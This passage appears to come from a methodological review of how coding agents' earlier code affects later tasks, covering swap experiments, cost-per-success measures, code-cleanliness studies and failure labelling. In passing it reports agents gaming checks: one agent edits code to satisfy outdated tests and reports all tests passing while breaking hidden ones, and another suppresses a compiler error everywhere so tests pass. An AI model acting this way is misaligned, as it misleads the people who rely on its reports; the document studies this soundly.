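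In the last two rows of the failure table, Claude Fable 5 failed 5.7% of requests after a successful repair and 22.7% after an unsuccessful one. This difference doesn't prove that repairs work, because a model is more likely to repair a mistake in an easy project, where the next request is also easier. A fairer comparison is between all cases where the model received the message, whether or not it repaired the mistake, and all cases where it did not receive it. Claude Fable 5's failure rate was 21.8% without the message and 15.1% with it. Across the five models, the rate was 6 to 11 points lower with the message.

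That drop comes only from the minority of mistakes that the models repaired. Dividing it by the share repaired gives a rough effect of 15 to 24 points for each repaired mistake, depending on the model. This calculation assumes that the message helps only by prompting the repair. I find this estimate the most informative in the study because the comparison keeps the code's author and the requests the same, so neither debt nor difficulty can explain the result. It applies only to mistakes that an agent can fix after such a vague message, which may not be the most damaging ones.

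Sending the message after every failure in a chain raised completion for all ten models, though the intervals for three of them include zero (see the chain table). It also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent had to repair its code in a new conversation without remembering why it had written it that way.

### Several mistakes at once

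When Cuadron and Gupta followed the chains further after a mistake, Claude Fable 5 generally failed more often as open mistakes accumulated. It failed 8.0% of requests with no open mistake underneath, 12.7% with one, 36.1% with two, 33.7% with three, 66.1% with four and 92.5% with five or more.

The odds ratio of failure for each additional open mistake is 2.28 for Claude Fable 5 (interval 1.69 to 3.86), 2.20 for GPT-6 Astra (1.69 to 2.79), 2.32 for Kimi K3 (1.97 to 3.00), and 1.72 for both GPT-5.6 Sol (1.49 to 2.05) and GLM-5.2 (1.56 to 1.92). At an odds ratio of 2.28, one more open mistake would raise a failure rate of 8% to about 17%.

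These ratios compare requests that differ in more than their number of open mistakes, so they don't measure the effect of one more mistake. A request with four open mistakes comes late in the chain, in a project where the agent has already failed several times, and the agent would probably fail it often even from clean code. Comparison with the developers' code removed half of the apparent effect of a single mistake for Claude Fable 5, but there is no such comparison for several mistakes. A proper test would put one, two or three known mistakes back into copies of the same certified repository and run the same request from each version.

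### Luck, limits and missing information

A step may be too hard for an agent from any starting state, but a single failure is weak evidence of this. Of the 44 chains that all ten models failed on the first attempt, only 19 remained unsolved after eight attempts each. GLM-5.3 solved 46% of chains on its first attempt and 76% within eight, while GPT-6.1 Sol rose only from 49% to 61%, so more of GLM-5.3's first-attempt failures were due to chance.

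Individual requests that no model can do are even rarer. The models failed 4,787 requests on their first attempts, but 96% of these were passed from a correct state by some model or on another attempt. Even requests that look impossible may be doable. Inside a chain, the ten models passed the specifications that two strong models had earlier failed only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others. Cuadron and Gupta had rewritten about a quarter of all specifications in the meantime, but that probably explains only part of why the gap was so small.

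Limits on time or length can make a step look too hard. Raising them for both starting states shows whether the success rates change. If success from the reference rises, the limit was causing some of the failures. Cuadron and Gupta's main runs allowed unlimited model calls, and at most 5 of each model's 280 chains ran out of tool time or conversation space, so higher limits would have changed little. Peng and colleagues note that an agent tested on separate steps may get more total time than one doing the whole task. They suggest matching the budget both per step and overall.

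More attempts can also fail to help because the agent lacks information. When Cuadron and Gupta repeated the bare failure message for up to eight rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of repaired mistakes rose from 30% to 54% and Kimi K3's from 31% to 59%, but the last two rounds together added only about three points or less. Naming the failing tests raised the repair rates after a single round to 46% and 47%, respectively. The models could therefore fix many of the mistakes that remained after the first bare message once they knew which tests were failing.

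The tools around the model have a limited effect. Four models tried a sample of 58 chains with three other agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex. No model completed more chains with these than with the original program, and when a model failed a chain under both, its first failure came at the same request about half the time.

### Giving the same code to several agents

Running other agents from the same starting states shows whether a failure is specific to one agent. As with agents A and B earlier, the same code can cause more problems for one agent than for another.

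KC and Budathoki ran such a crossed design for interrupted tasks. Three models each started the same 75 tasks, which produced 510 saved repositories. Each model then continued from every repository under four ways of passing on information about the earlier work, for a total of 6,120 runs. In all nine pairings of models, the log of earlier work again reduced the number of actions. The repositories were half-finished, so these results don't measure debt, but the design would work equally well with finished steps.

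Their main experiment also shows why a tester should grade every starting state before handing it to a successor. Of its 181 saved repositories, 61 already solved the task, and much of the apparent success came from leaving a correct solution alone. Successors that received only the files succeeded in 34% to 46% of all cases, but in just 14% to 24% of the 110 cases where the work was unfinished.

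The second agent should receive only the repository, without the first agent's conversation. Ganz and colleagues found that inheriting another model's conversation can help or hurt, depending on which model takes over from which, so including it would mix its effect with the code's.

With two agents and two starting states, a step that agent A fails on its own code can have these results:

| A, from the reference | B, from A's code | B, from the reference | Likely cause of A's failure |
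|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A hard request or a faulty test |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | A limit of agent A |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The starting state |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The starting state, but B can cope with it |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The starting state and a limit of agent A |

Each entry should summarize several attempts, with a threshold set in advance, such as success in at least six of eight. With only one attempt per entry, all of these patterns would be equally likely if both agents had a 50% chance of success from either state.

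Claude Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests in all eight of its attempts at the cleo request, and Claude Opus 5.5 never broke them. This looks like a limit of Claude Opus 4.8, but its earlier code might also have contributed, because each model was extending decorators it had written itself. Having each model extend both versions of the decorators would separate the two explanations.

### Labelling errors without new runs

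All of these controls require new runs. Researchers can avoid that by reading the existing failed runs and judging where each error came from. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten agents on 73 tasks, each building one feature in 2 to 10 steps. The agents kept one conversation and received no test results. They passed 62.7% of first steps, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked.

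Three language models judged whether an earlier mistake had caused each failed step, based on the step itself, the hidden tests and the reference solution. They attributed 72.9% of failed later steps to an earlier mistake, 47.1% entirely and 25.9% partly. One of the researchers labelled 90 cases without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on every one.

Such agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not that the step would have succeeded without the mistake. A step can contain an inherited mistake and also be too hard for the agent. The labels also can't detect technical debt. Code that works but is hard to extend contains no mistake to label, so any failure it causes falls in the remaining 27%, along with hard tasks and new errors.

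Wang and colleagues partly control for difficulty by comparing agents on the same step of the same task. Agents that had passed the previous step passed the new feature's tests 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for agents that had failed it. This 44-point gap is larger than the 9 to 19 points that Cuadron and Gupta found with the developers' code. One reason may be that the steps in these tasks all extend a single feature and depend heavily on each other. Another is that the agents that failed the previous step were probably weaker on average, and comparing different agents can't correct for that.

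The labels are more useful for showing why mistakes persist. In 94.9% of the steps that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 steps and repaired it in 34 of them.

The reliability of such labels depends on what the judges see and how simple the question is. Cuadron and Gupta asked two models to assign one of 17 causes to each of 275 failures, and the models chose the same cause only 55% of the time. When models judged finished code without the hidden tests, even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations.

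A tester with a small budget can combine the two methods by labelling every failure and then rerunning a random sample from both starting states. Suppose the judges blamed 100 failed steps entirely on an earlier mistake, and when rerun, 60 of them succeed from the reference and 10 from the agent's own code. The starting state would then account for about half of those failures.

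## Measuring added cost when the later step still succeeds

Bad code can make a later step take more work without making it fail. In the expense program, the agent may find all eleven pieces of format code, write the missing twelfth and pass the currency tests. The swap then counts as a success from both starting states, even if the agent did twice the work when starting from its own code. Most of Cuadron and Gupta's comparisons of certified code were ties of this kind, so any debt in them could appear only in the amount of work the agent did.

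### What to count

| Measure | What it counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Includes old conversation that the model reads again |
| Turns | Exchanges between the model and its tools | One turn may read a line or a whole file |
| Files reread | Returns to a file that the agent has already edited | Counts are small, so percentages jump around |
| Lines changed | Size of the final patch | Leaves out searching and reading |
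| Money | The bill for the run | Depends on prices, caching and the agent program |
| Human hours | Time that people spend on the change | Slow and expensive to collect |

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. The agent program resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so input tokens grow faster than the work does. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, a run of 20 turns uses about 1 million input tokens and a run of 40 turns uses about 4 million. A token count therefore exaggerates the extra work in a long run compared with a turn count.

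The bill usually rises less steeply than the amount of text processed, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, record ten measures of each run but leave out monetary cost, because prices and caching are not properties of the code. Cost also depends on the agent program. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), the model Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but at a higher cost. The runs compared in a swap therefore need the same agent program and the same prices.

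### Runs that drop out of the average

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the currency request from each starting state, and all six would succeed if they ran to the end. The attempts from the reference would cost $2, $3 and $4, and those from the agent's own code would cost $2, $4 and $9. But the experimenter stops any run that reaches $5, so the $9 run fails after spending $5.

| Way of counting | Reference | Agent's own code |
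|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs, without a limit | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Average of all runs, with the limit | $3.00 | $3.67 |
| Average of successful runs, with the limit | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total cost divided by successes, with the limit | $3.00 | $5.50 |

The agent's own code adds $2 to the average cost, but with the limit in place only a third of that increase is measured. Averaging only the successful runs shows no increase at all, because it leaves out the run in which the code caused the most trouble.

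Averages over successful runs also mislead when the two sides of a comparison solve different tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller model. Claude averaged 29.1 steps per solved task and the smaller model 24.9, but on the tasks that both solved, the averages were 25.6 and 24.8. Most of the gap came from the difference in which tasks each model solved. An experimenter can likewise restrict the comparison to tasks that succeed from both starting states. This is fairer, but it leaves out every task where the starting code determined whether the agent succeeded.

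Failed runs can also use the most resources. Trivedi and Schmitt cite earlier work in which unsolved attempts used four times the resources of solved ones on average. Many runs also hit their limits. In *SWE-smith*, run limits were involved in 53% of the smaller model's failures. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers let agents continue from points partway through a run, and 31% of the continuations used up their budget. *StopLoss* (2026) warns that a rule for stopping unpromising runs early can silently lower the success rate.

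A limit therefore turns some added cost into failures. The experimenter should report how many runs hit it on each side.

### Expected cost per success

The last row of the table combines cost and failure in one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct solution as

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

where $C$ is the average cost of an attempt and $R$ is its chance of success. If attempts are independent, the agent needs $1/R$ of them on average and pays $C$ for each.

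Suppose agent A from the earlier example spends $4.00 per attempt when it starts from the reference, where it succeeds 80% of the time, and $4.40 when it starts from its own code, where it succeeds 68% of the time. The average cost per success is then $5.00 from the reference and $6.47 from A's own code. The cost per attempt rises by 10%, but the cost per success rises by 29% because A also needs more attempts for each success.

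The formula assumes that each new attempt starts from the same saved state with the same chance of success, and that somebody notices when an attempt fails. If a developer has to review each attempt, $C$ should include the cost of the review. The formula doesn't cover unnoticed mistakes, because nobody retries the step and the mistake harms later steps instead.

Erol and colleagues apply the formula to each task separately, then average the results. The order matters when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose A always succeeds on half of the tasks. On the other half, it succeeds 60% of the time when it starts from the reference and 36% when it starts from its own code. The overall success rates are still 80% and 68%, but the average cost per success is now $5.33 from the reference and $8.31 from A's own code, a rise of 56%.

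If the agent can never solve a task, the cost per success is infinite. Erol and colleagues deal with this by including a human expert as an alternative, at the price of the expert's time. A team can do something similar by letting the agent try once and having a developer finish whatever fails. If the developer costs $100 per failed task, the expected cost is

$$C + (1 - R) \times 100$$

which gives $24.00 from the reference and $36.40 from A's own code. The rise is now 52%, and nearly all of it comes from the failures. Whether a 12-point loss of success or a 10% rise in tokens matters more thus depends on what happens after a failure.

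### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Trivedi and Schmitt gave an agent the same tasks in pairs of repositories that behave alike but differ in cleanliness. They measured cleanliness by counting rule violations with SonarQube, a program that checks source code without running it. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

The study, from May 2026, has six pairs, three mainly in Java and three mainly in Python. For three pairs, agents made a clean private SonarSource repository messier by duplicating logic, merging helper functions into the code that called them, and adding dead code. For the other three, agents removed violations from a public project. The agents reran the tests as they worked to keep the behaviour the same. In each pair, the messier version has 3.6 to 45 times as many violations per line.

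The 33 tasks mostly involve code where the two versions differ a lot. The task descriptions name no files or functions, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself. One task in Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, is to record which stage of a launch failed. The hidden tests use only the program's public interface. A reference solution had to pass them in both versions, and the untouched repositories had to fail them. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times in each version, 660 runs in total.

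| Measure | Cleaner version compared with messier |
|---|---|
| Share of hidden tests passed | 0.913 against 0.921 |
| Input tokens | −7.1% |
| Output tokens | −8.5% |
| Messages in the conversation | −7.0% |
| Different files read | +3.2% |
| Rereads of edited files | −33.8% |
| Lines edited | −3.2% |

So the agent did equally well on both versions but used fewer tokens on the cleaner one. The first row is the average share of tests passed, not the share of tasks solved, so it can't be used directly in the formula for cost per success. The tests also cover only the new behaviour, and the agent may have broken other behaviour more often in one version than in the other.

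The 7.1% reduction is an average over tasks with very different results. With six calibration tasks excluded, the change in input tokens ranged from −47% to +44%, with a median of −4.5%. The cleaner version used fewer tokens on 16 of the 27 tasks and more on 11. A fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 27 tosses about 22% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a reduction. Trivedi and Schmitt give no confidence interval for the average, and single runs of the same task vary widely. The fall in rereads is more convincing because it appears in all six repositories.

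The calibration tasks are simple changes in places where both versions have identical code, such as adding a log message when the program starts, so cleanliness should not affect the results. The agent passed the same share of tests in both versions but used 3.8% more input tokens in the cleaner one. With only six tasks, chance can therefore produce a difference about half as large as the main result. Rereads fell by 75% on these tasks, but that figure comes from just three rereads in one task.

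The saving came mainly from the 14 tasks that span several modules, where input tokens fell by 10.7% and rereads by half. On the 13 tasks in dense, complicated functions, input tokens rose by 1.8%. Splitting up a large function makes it easier to find the right piece but spreads the code over more places. In the Java library BCEL, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could find the relevant helper with a text search and used 35% fewer input tokens. In Genie, the clean-up added helpers around the central function but left its logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens on one task there.

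Cleaning the code also changed the number of comments, which could raise or lower token use. To check this, Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs and made five new runs per task and version. In the two pairs that had similar amounts of comment to begin with, the cleaner version's token use relative to the messier version's hardly changed (from −29.0% to −30.6%, and from +5.2% to +3.0%). In the other two, the cleaner version originally had more comments. Its token use went from 1.2% above the messier version's to 18.0% below in one pair, and from 1.3% above to 8.5% below in the other. Part of the change in the first of these came from shorter files, but a 13% saving remained after adjusting for length. Comments therefore don't explain the advantage of clean code and may have hidden some of it. Only one of the four pairs had any saving before the comments were evened out,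 so the overall average depends heavily on a few repositories.

The study's outlier filter may also hide some debt. Before averaging, the study drops any run more than 50% above or below the median for its task and version, which removes 9.7% of runs. This makes the averages steadier, but if messy code occasionally sends an agent on a very long search, the filter removes those runs. Publishing the results with and without the filter would show whether it hides debt.

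The evidence comes from one model in one agent program. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also tried the tasks, but it passed too few tests for a useful comparison of cost. The authors chose the repositories, produced both versions and wrote the tasks, and they acknowledge that any bias in those choices would affect the results. Their employer also has an interest in showing that fewer SonarQube violations save money, but they do report the unchanged pass rate and the tasks on which clean code cost more.

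The study shows that the state of the code can affect how many tokens an agent uses without affecting whether it succeeds. It doesn't measure how much an agent's own early code adds, because neither version in these pairs is what an agent leaves behind after a series of requests. Experiments that swap certified code could measure that with almost no extra work, since the experimenter already has both runs and only needs to record their tokens.

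### How much of the cost is just length

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) covers 465 code changes written by agents. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene, where Borg works, calculates from signs of poor structure. Four agents reviewed each change and a fifth made the fixes, using each of three models in turn. Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. At those rates, a typical healthy change (9.7) would use about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one (2.8).

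File size explained this association, but the number of lines changed did not. Once the authors adjusted for file size, CodeHealth no longer predicted the cost. They interpret this to mean that unhealthy code costs more because its files are longer. The study is observational, so something else, such as a difficult subject, could cause both the long files and the low scores. In Orlanski and colleagues' results, too, program length predicted the cost of the next step much better than erosion did.

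Whether to adjust for length depends on the decision the measurement will inform. If an agent writes 900 lines where the reference needs 300, the extra 600 lines are part of what its early work adds to later work, and the swap measurement should include their effect. Someone deciding whether to reorganize code without shortening it needs the adjusted figure instead.

### When people do the later work

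Experiments with people are harder to run, because nobody can return a developer to the state of not having seen the task. In 2013, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, reported one that comes close to a swap. Four companies had independently built the same web-based information system from the same requirements. Six professional developers each made the same three changes to two of these systems, while a plug-in in their code editor recorded the time they spent on every file. Hiring them cost about €50,000. The developers needed about 40% less time on their second system, so the researchers adjusted the hours for the order of the work:

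| System | Lines of code | Lines per file | Adjusted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,943 | 149 | 24 |
| B | 30,429 | 189 | 39 |
| C | 10,440 | 180 | 17 |
| D | 11,303 | 89 | 28 |

The same changes took 2.3 times as long in system B as in system C, a far larger difference than the 7% in tokens between clean and messy code. But each average covers only two or three developers, and two people working on the same system in the same round could differ almost twofold. Systems C and D are nearly the same length, and D's files are half as long as C's, yet the changes took much longer in D, so small files evidently don't guarantee easy changes.

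Sjøberg and colleagues also tested whether 12 code smells (recognizable patterns of poor design) predicted the time spent on a file. Several did at first, but after the researchers adjusted for file size and the number of changes to the file, none was associated with more time and one was associated with less. A model with file size explained 38% of the variation in time, slightly more than a model with all 12 smells (36%). A later review of 38 studies, *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, describes the evidence on smells and measured effort as inconsistent.

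These results count against refactoring code just to remove smells, but they may understate the harm of bad design. A badly designed file may need more changes before it works, and adjusting for the number of changes removes that part of the harm from the estimate. The systems had also not yet gone through repeated rounds of changes. The number of lines changed can serve as a rough substitute when hours can't be measured, since it had a correlation of 0.59 with the time spent on an existing file in this study.

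Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested the effect of authorship more directly. Of their 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application. They produced 76 solutions that passed the acceptance tests, about half of them written with AI assistance. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

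The median time was 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, with a p-value of 0.56, so the results are consistent with both a substantial saving and a moderate loss. The researchers assigned 225 people to the second phase and wanted 128 valid solutions, but got 75. About half of all participants also took breaks or worked in several sittings, so many of the times are the developers' own estimates.

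The comparison includes only developers whose extension passed the tests. If the AI-assisted code had made some people give up, their hours would not appear in either median, which is the same problem as averaging only an agent's successful runs. The AI tools date from late 2024, and developers mostly used them for suggestions and chat while staying in charge of the design. The result is therefore weak evidence about code that agents write on their own today, or about people who take over such code after twenty requests.

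### Fixes to changes that projects have already accepted

Real projects offer much larger samples. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed pull requests merged into the main code of popular open-source projects and looked for later fixes to the same files within 30 days. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.41 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95% interval 1.19 to 1.68). A fix to the same file may concern something else, so the study also used human annotators and a language model to pick out fixes to the original change itself. Those followed 3.68% of agent changes and 2.34% of human ones, and the odds within repositories were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (1.10 to 2.39).

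This comparison can't show whether a person's version of the same change would have needed a fix. Developers may give agents different kinds of tasks from the ones they do themselves, and comparing changes within one repository removes differences between projects but not between tasks. The chance of a fix also depends on who is looking for problems. For agent changes, the agent that made the change also made 69.6% of the fixes, and a team with an agent at hand may repair small flaws that another team would leave alone. A fix usually corrects a mistake that was missed earlier, so even a perfectly matched comparison would mostly measure mistakes, not the effort of extending working code.

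Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a different pattern in the same collection of pull requests by following each merged change for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by the agent Devin. No agent's changes led to clearly more follow-up commits per changed line than people's did. But this measure makes large changes look better, because it counts commits to one file and divides by the lines in the whole change. Claude Code's median change had 495 lines and the median human change had 52, so the same number of follow-up commits would make Claude Code look almost ten times better. Kraishan also points out that the agents were not assigned to tasks at random.

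*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) came closer to a causal estimate by comparing how projects changed after adopting agents with how similar projects changed without adopting them. Adoption raised the number of SonarQube warnings by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%, but the study did not measure whether later changes took more work. In the minimal pairs, violations per line differed by a factor of at least 3.6, while token use differed by only 7% on average. If that relationship holds elsewhere, an 18% rise in warnings would add very little to an agent's token use, though the rise in complexity could add more.

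## Tracing the effect to particular choices

Swapping the whole repository can show that an agent's early code made a later step harder, but not which choice in that code made it harder. Someone who wants to repair the code or give the agent better instructions needs to know which choice it was. The easiest approach is to look for properties that the failures share, but this gives only weak evidence of a cause. Tracing each error to its origin gives better evidence. The best evidence comes from changing one choice, leaving everything else alone, and rerunning the later step.

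### Properties that predict failure

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* looks for such properties among its discordant pairs. The researchers had complete data on 405 pairs, and in 64.7% of them the agent succeeded only from the developers' code. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair changes the odds of an outcome when the other features stay the same:

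$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{12} + \text{terms for the model and the benchmark}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the success came from the developers' code, and the $x$'s are twelve features. The odds ratio for a feature is $e^{\beta}$. A ratio above 1 means the feature makes a success from the developers' code alone more likely. The table shows seven of the twelve features: the four measures of the early code's complexity and length, and the three that clearly predict the outcome.

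| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of the early code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity of the early code | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Halstead volume of the early code | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Length of the early code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Length of the code after the later step | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
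| How often the other three models solved the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

Each measure of complexity or length is the difference between the agent's version and the developers' version. Cognitive complexity gives extra weight to nested control structures, and Halstead volume depends on the number of operators and operands.

None of the four measures of the early code predicts which version succeeds. But their intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect, and CodeThread's instructions are so detailed that the agent has little room to write unusually complex code. The length of the code after the later step does predict the outcome, but it isn't an early choice. Bad early code may have forced the agent to write more, in which case the regression's estimate for length includes harm that the early code did.

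The only early choice that predicts the outcome is a change to how a function checks its input or handles errors. In the expense program, the developers' loading function might stop with an error when a row has no amount, while the agent's might treat the missing amount as zero. Both versions pass if no test contains such a row. The odds ratio of 1.83 means that if the developers' version won 60% of the discordant pairs without such a change, it would win about 73% of the discordant pairs with one.

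A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, identified these changes by comparing the two versions of each function. A person checked 50 of its labels and confirmed 48, but could see each label before deciding. With labels from a second model, the odds ratio was 1.70. The labels therefore seem reliable enough, but the odds ratio may partly reflect other differences, because the model had to choose the label about input checks or error handling over any about changed return values or side effects when several applied.

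The association could also be a coincidence. With twelve features, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in eight. Functions that receive many kinds of odd input may also be harder to extend, whoever wrote them. The regression also explains little overall, with a McFadden R² of 0.069, where 0 means the features are useless and 1 means perfect prediction. Each pair consists of single runs, so luck probably decided many of them, and no feature of the code could predict those.

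### Reading the failures one by one

The researchers also used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to judge whether a difference in the agent's early code had caused each later failure. They gave the model both of the agent's patches, a description of the difference and the test output. To attribute a failure to the difference, the model had to cite a failing test or a line of the error output, along with the code responsible.

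The question covered 262 of the 292 tasks that the agent solved only from the developers' code. In the other 30, the two versions of the early code differed only in style or not at all. The later step left the difference in place in 225 cases (85.9%), corrected part of it in 19 and removed it in 18. These were the verdicts on the cause:

| Did the early difference cause the failure? | Cases | Share |
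|---|---|---|
| Yes | 54 | 20.6% |
| No | 195 | 74.4% |
| Unclear | 12 | 4.6% |
| Not applicable, because the run passed | 1 | 0.4% |

The paper gives 74.4% as the remainder after the 20.6%, but that figure covers only the "no" row. The full remainder is 208 cases, or 79.4%. The single "passed" verdict must be an error, since the agent's version failed in all of these cases. The paper also presents the 20.6% as a result about input checks and error handling, but the table covers every kind of difference except pure style.

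Luck alone would produce many of the 292 failures, so a share of 20.6% is larger than it may seem. The agent's net loss on its own code was only 130 tasks, and the 54 blamed cases equal about two fifths of that.

Some of the blamed cases are easy to follow. In one Go program, the developers' function stores the time of the latest heartbeat signal when there is no error, while the agent's function returns without storing it. The later step needed that time, got an empty date instead and failed its test. In a C program for managing a cluster of servers, the developers' function reports failure when it can't move a block of data, while the agent's version prints certain errors and continues. As with the disabled menu option, both look like mistakes that the tests missed.

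This method's weakness is that it involved no reruns. A model that reads a failed patch next to a known flaw may find a connection even if the flaw didn't contribute to the failure. The researchers could estimate how often this happens from data they already have, because the model judged 2,153 cases, including tasks that failed from both starting states. If it also attributed about 20% of those failures to the agent's early code, the 54 cases would be weak evidence that particular flaws caused failures.

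A swap and a close reading support each other when they cover the same case. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* describes an agent whose first change to the Python library unidiff split its input into lines and failed the hidden tests. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own code and reused the faulty logic. The paired runs suggest that the early code mattered, and the reused logic shows how the fault carried over into the next task.

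### Following a broken test through later steps

Deng and colleagues start from the tests instead of the code. Whenever a test that used to pass begins to fail, they follow it through every later milestone until it passes again or the run ends. They call this record an error chain, and they classify each event in it by what happened to the test:

| Type of event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The failure begins here |
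| Induced | An unrelated change causes the failure |
| Inherited | The failure comes from an earlier milestone that this one depends on |
| Missing | The test can't run, for example because the code doesn't compile |
| Healed | The test passes again |

They did this for one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. As the projects went on, missing tests and failures inherited from old problems made up a growing share of events. Cuadron and Gupta found similar persistence in their ten models, where only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some request ever passed again.

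To find out why the chains began, Deng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the agent's changes with the developers' patch and the specification. The model classified each root cause as faulty logic, a missing component, or an unnecessary change that broke something else. Faulty logic accounted for about 57% of all events. This figure reflects both how common logic errors were and how long they lasted, so it isn't the share of the agent's mistakes that were logic errors. An error that lasts for ten milestones adds far more events than one that the agent repairs at the next.

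An error chain does not always start with an early choice. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, for the Python library lkml, the second request required a named block to appear without a colon after the name. The fourth request was only for a function that prints lists. The repository still contained two old tests that required the colon, because their replacements were hidden in the grader. Claude Fable 5 noticed that these tests failed, added the colon and reported that all 87 tests passed, but the change broke two hidden tests from the second and third requests. The early code was correct, and the harm came from the outdated tests and the decision to satisfy them.

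Error chains also miss technical debt that breaks no test. Deng and colleagues describe two examples from nushell, a command shell. In the first, the agent was asked to make the shell report an error when a `break` or `continue` command appears outside a loop. The developers added a check and exempted one known false alarm. The agent instead deleted the function that tells the compiler whether it is inside a loop, and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests passed only because another part of the compiler happened to catch the error.

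In the second example, the agent's type checker stored the expected type as plain text, while the developers kept it as structured data that other code can inspect. The agent also left 35 lines of duplicate logic elsewhere. Deng and colleagues expect such choices to make later milestones harder. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by rerunning a later milestone with and without those choices.

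### Labels for 4,787 failed requests

Cuadron and Gupta had a model label all 4,787 failed requests from their ten models' first attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol read the specification, the agent's changes, the failing tests, the developers' patch and a shortened record of the run, then chose one of 17 labels. The table groups the labels and gives percentages:

| Label | First failure in a chain | Later failures | All |
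|---|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 44.0 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Left out a requirement | 10.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Wrong logic | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| New code that the tested path never reaches | 5.4 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Other causes on the agent's side | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Suspected faulty test | 24.3 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| No label | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The first failures are the most useful for studying debt because the agent has passed every earlier request, so there is no known earlier mistake to explain them. Breaking existing behaviour is the most common label for these failures, and the test results alone give almost the same share (44.4%). In 85% of these cases, the agent broke a test that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed, usually about three requests back. The agent therefore often damages its own earlier work, but neither this result nor the labels show whether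 that work was fragile or the agent was careless.

A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, investigated the 1,733 failures in the last two rows by running code in the agents' repositories. It confirmed that 795 were due to faulty tests, which were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. It attributed 743 to causes on the agent's side and left 195 unlabeled. Faulty tests therefore account for about 17% of all failures, half of what the first model suspected from reading alone.

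These faults can mislead an experimenter looking for harmful choices. For 1,679 of the 1,733 requests, at least one attempt from a correct state passed, so a faulty test may still be possible to pass. A test that fits the developers' code too closely can therefore make a harmless choice look harmful in a swap.

The study's final chart adds to the problem. It attributes 19% of failures to the agent's unverified assumptions, but the published counts seem to give that share only if the chart includes at least 400 of the 795 test faults.

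The labels are also imprecise. On 275 earlier cases, the two models chose the same label only 55% of the time, and merging the labels into broad classes raised agreement to just 62%. Their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Cuadron and Gupta report that the models usually described the same events but disagreed about what to call them. No person or second model relabelled the 4,787 failures, and the authors treat the labels as indicative. The labels can help researchers choose what to test next, but they are too imprecise for estimating how much harm a choice did.

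### Changing one choice and rerunning the step

A partial swap changes one shortcut and leaves the rest of the starting state alone. The experimenter can repair the shortcut in the agent's code or insert it into the reference:

1. Describe the shortcut in one sentence before running the later step from any edited code.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the later request make the edit. An editor who knows that currencies come next might prepare the code for them.
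3. Run all the hidden tests for the earlier steps on the edited code, and compare its output with the original's on additional inputs.
4. Run the later step several times from the edited code and several times from the unedited code, with a new conversation each time.

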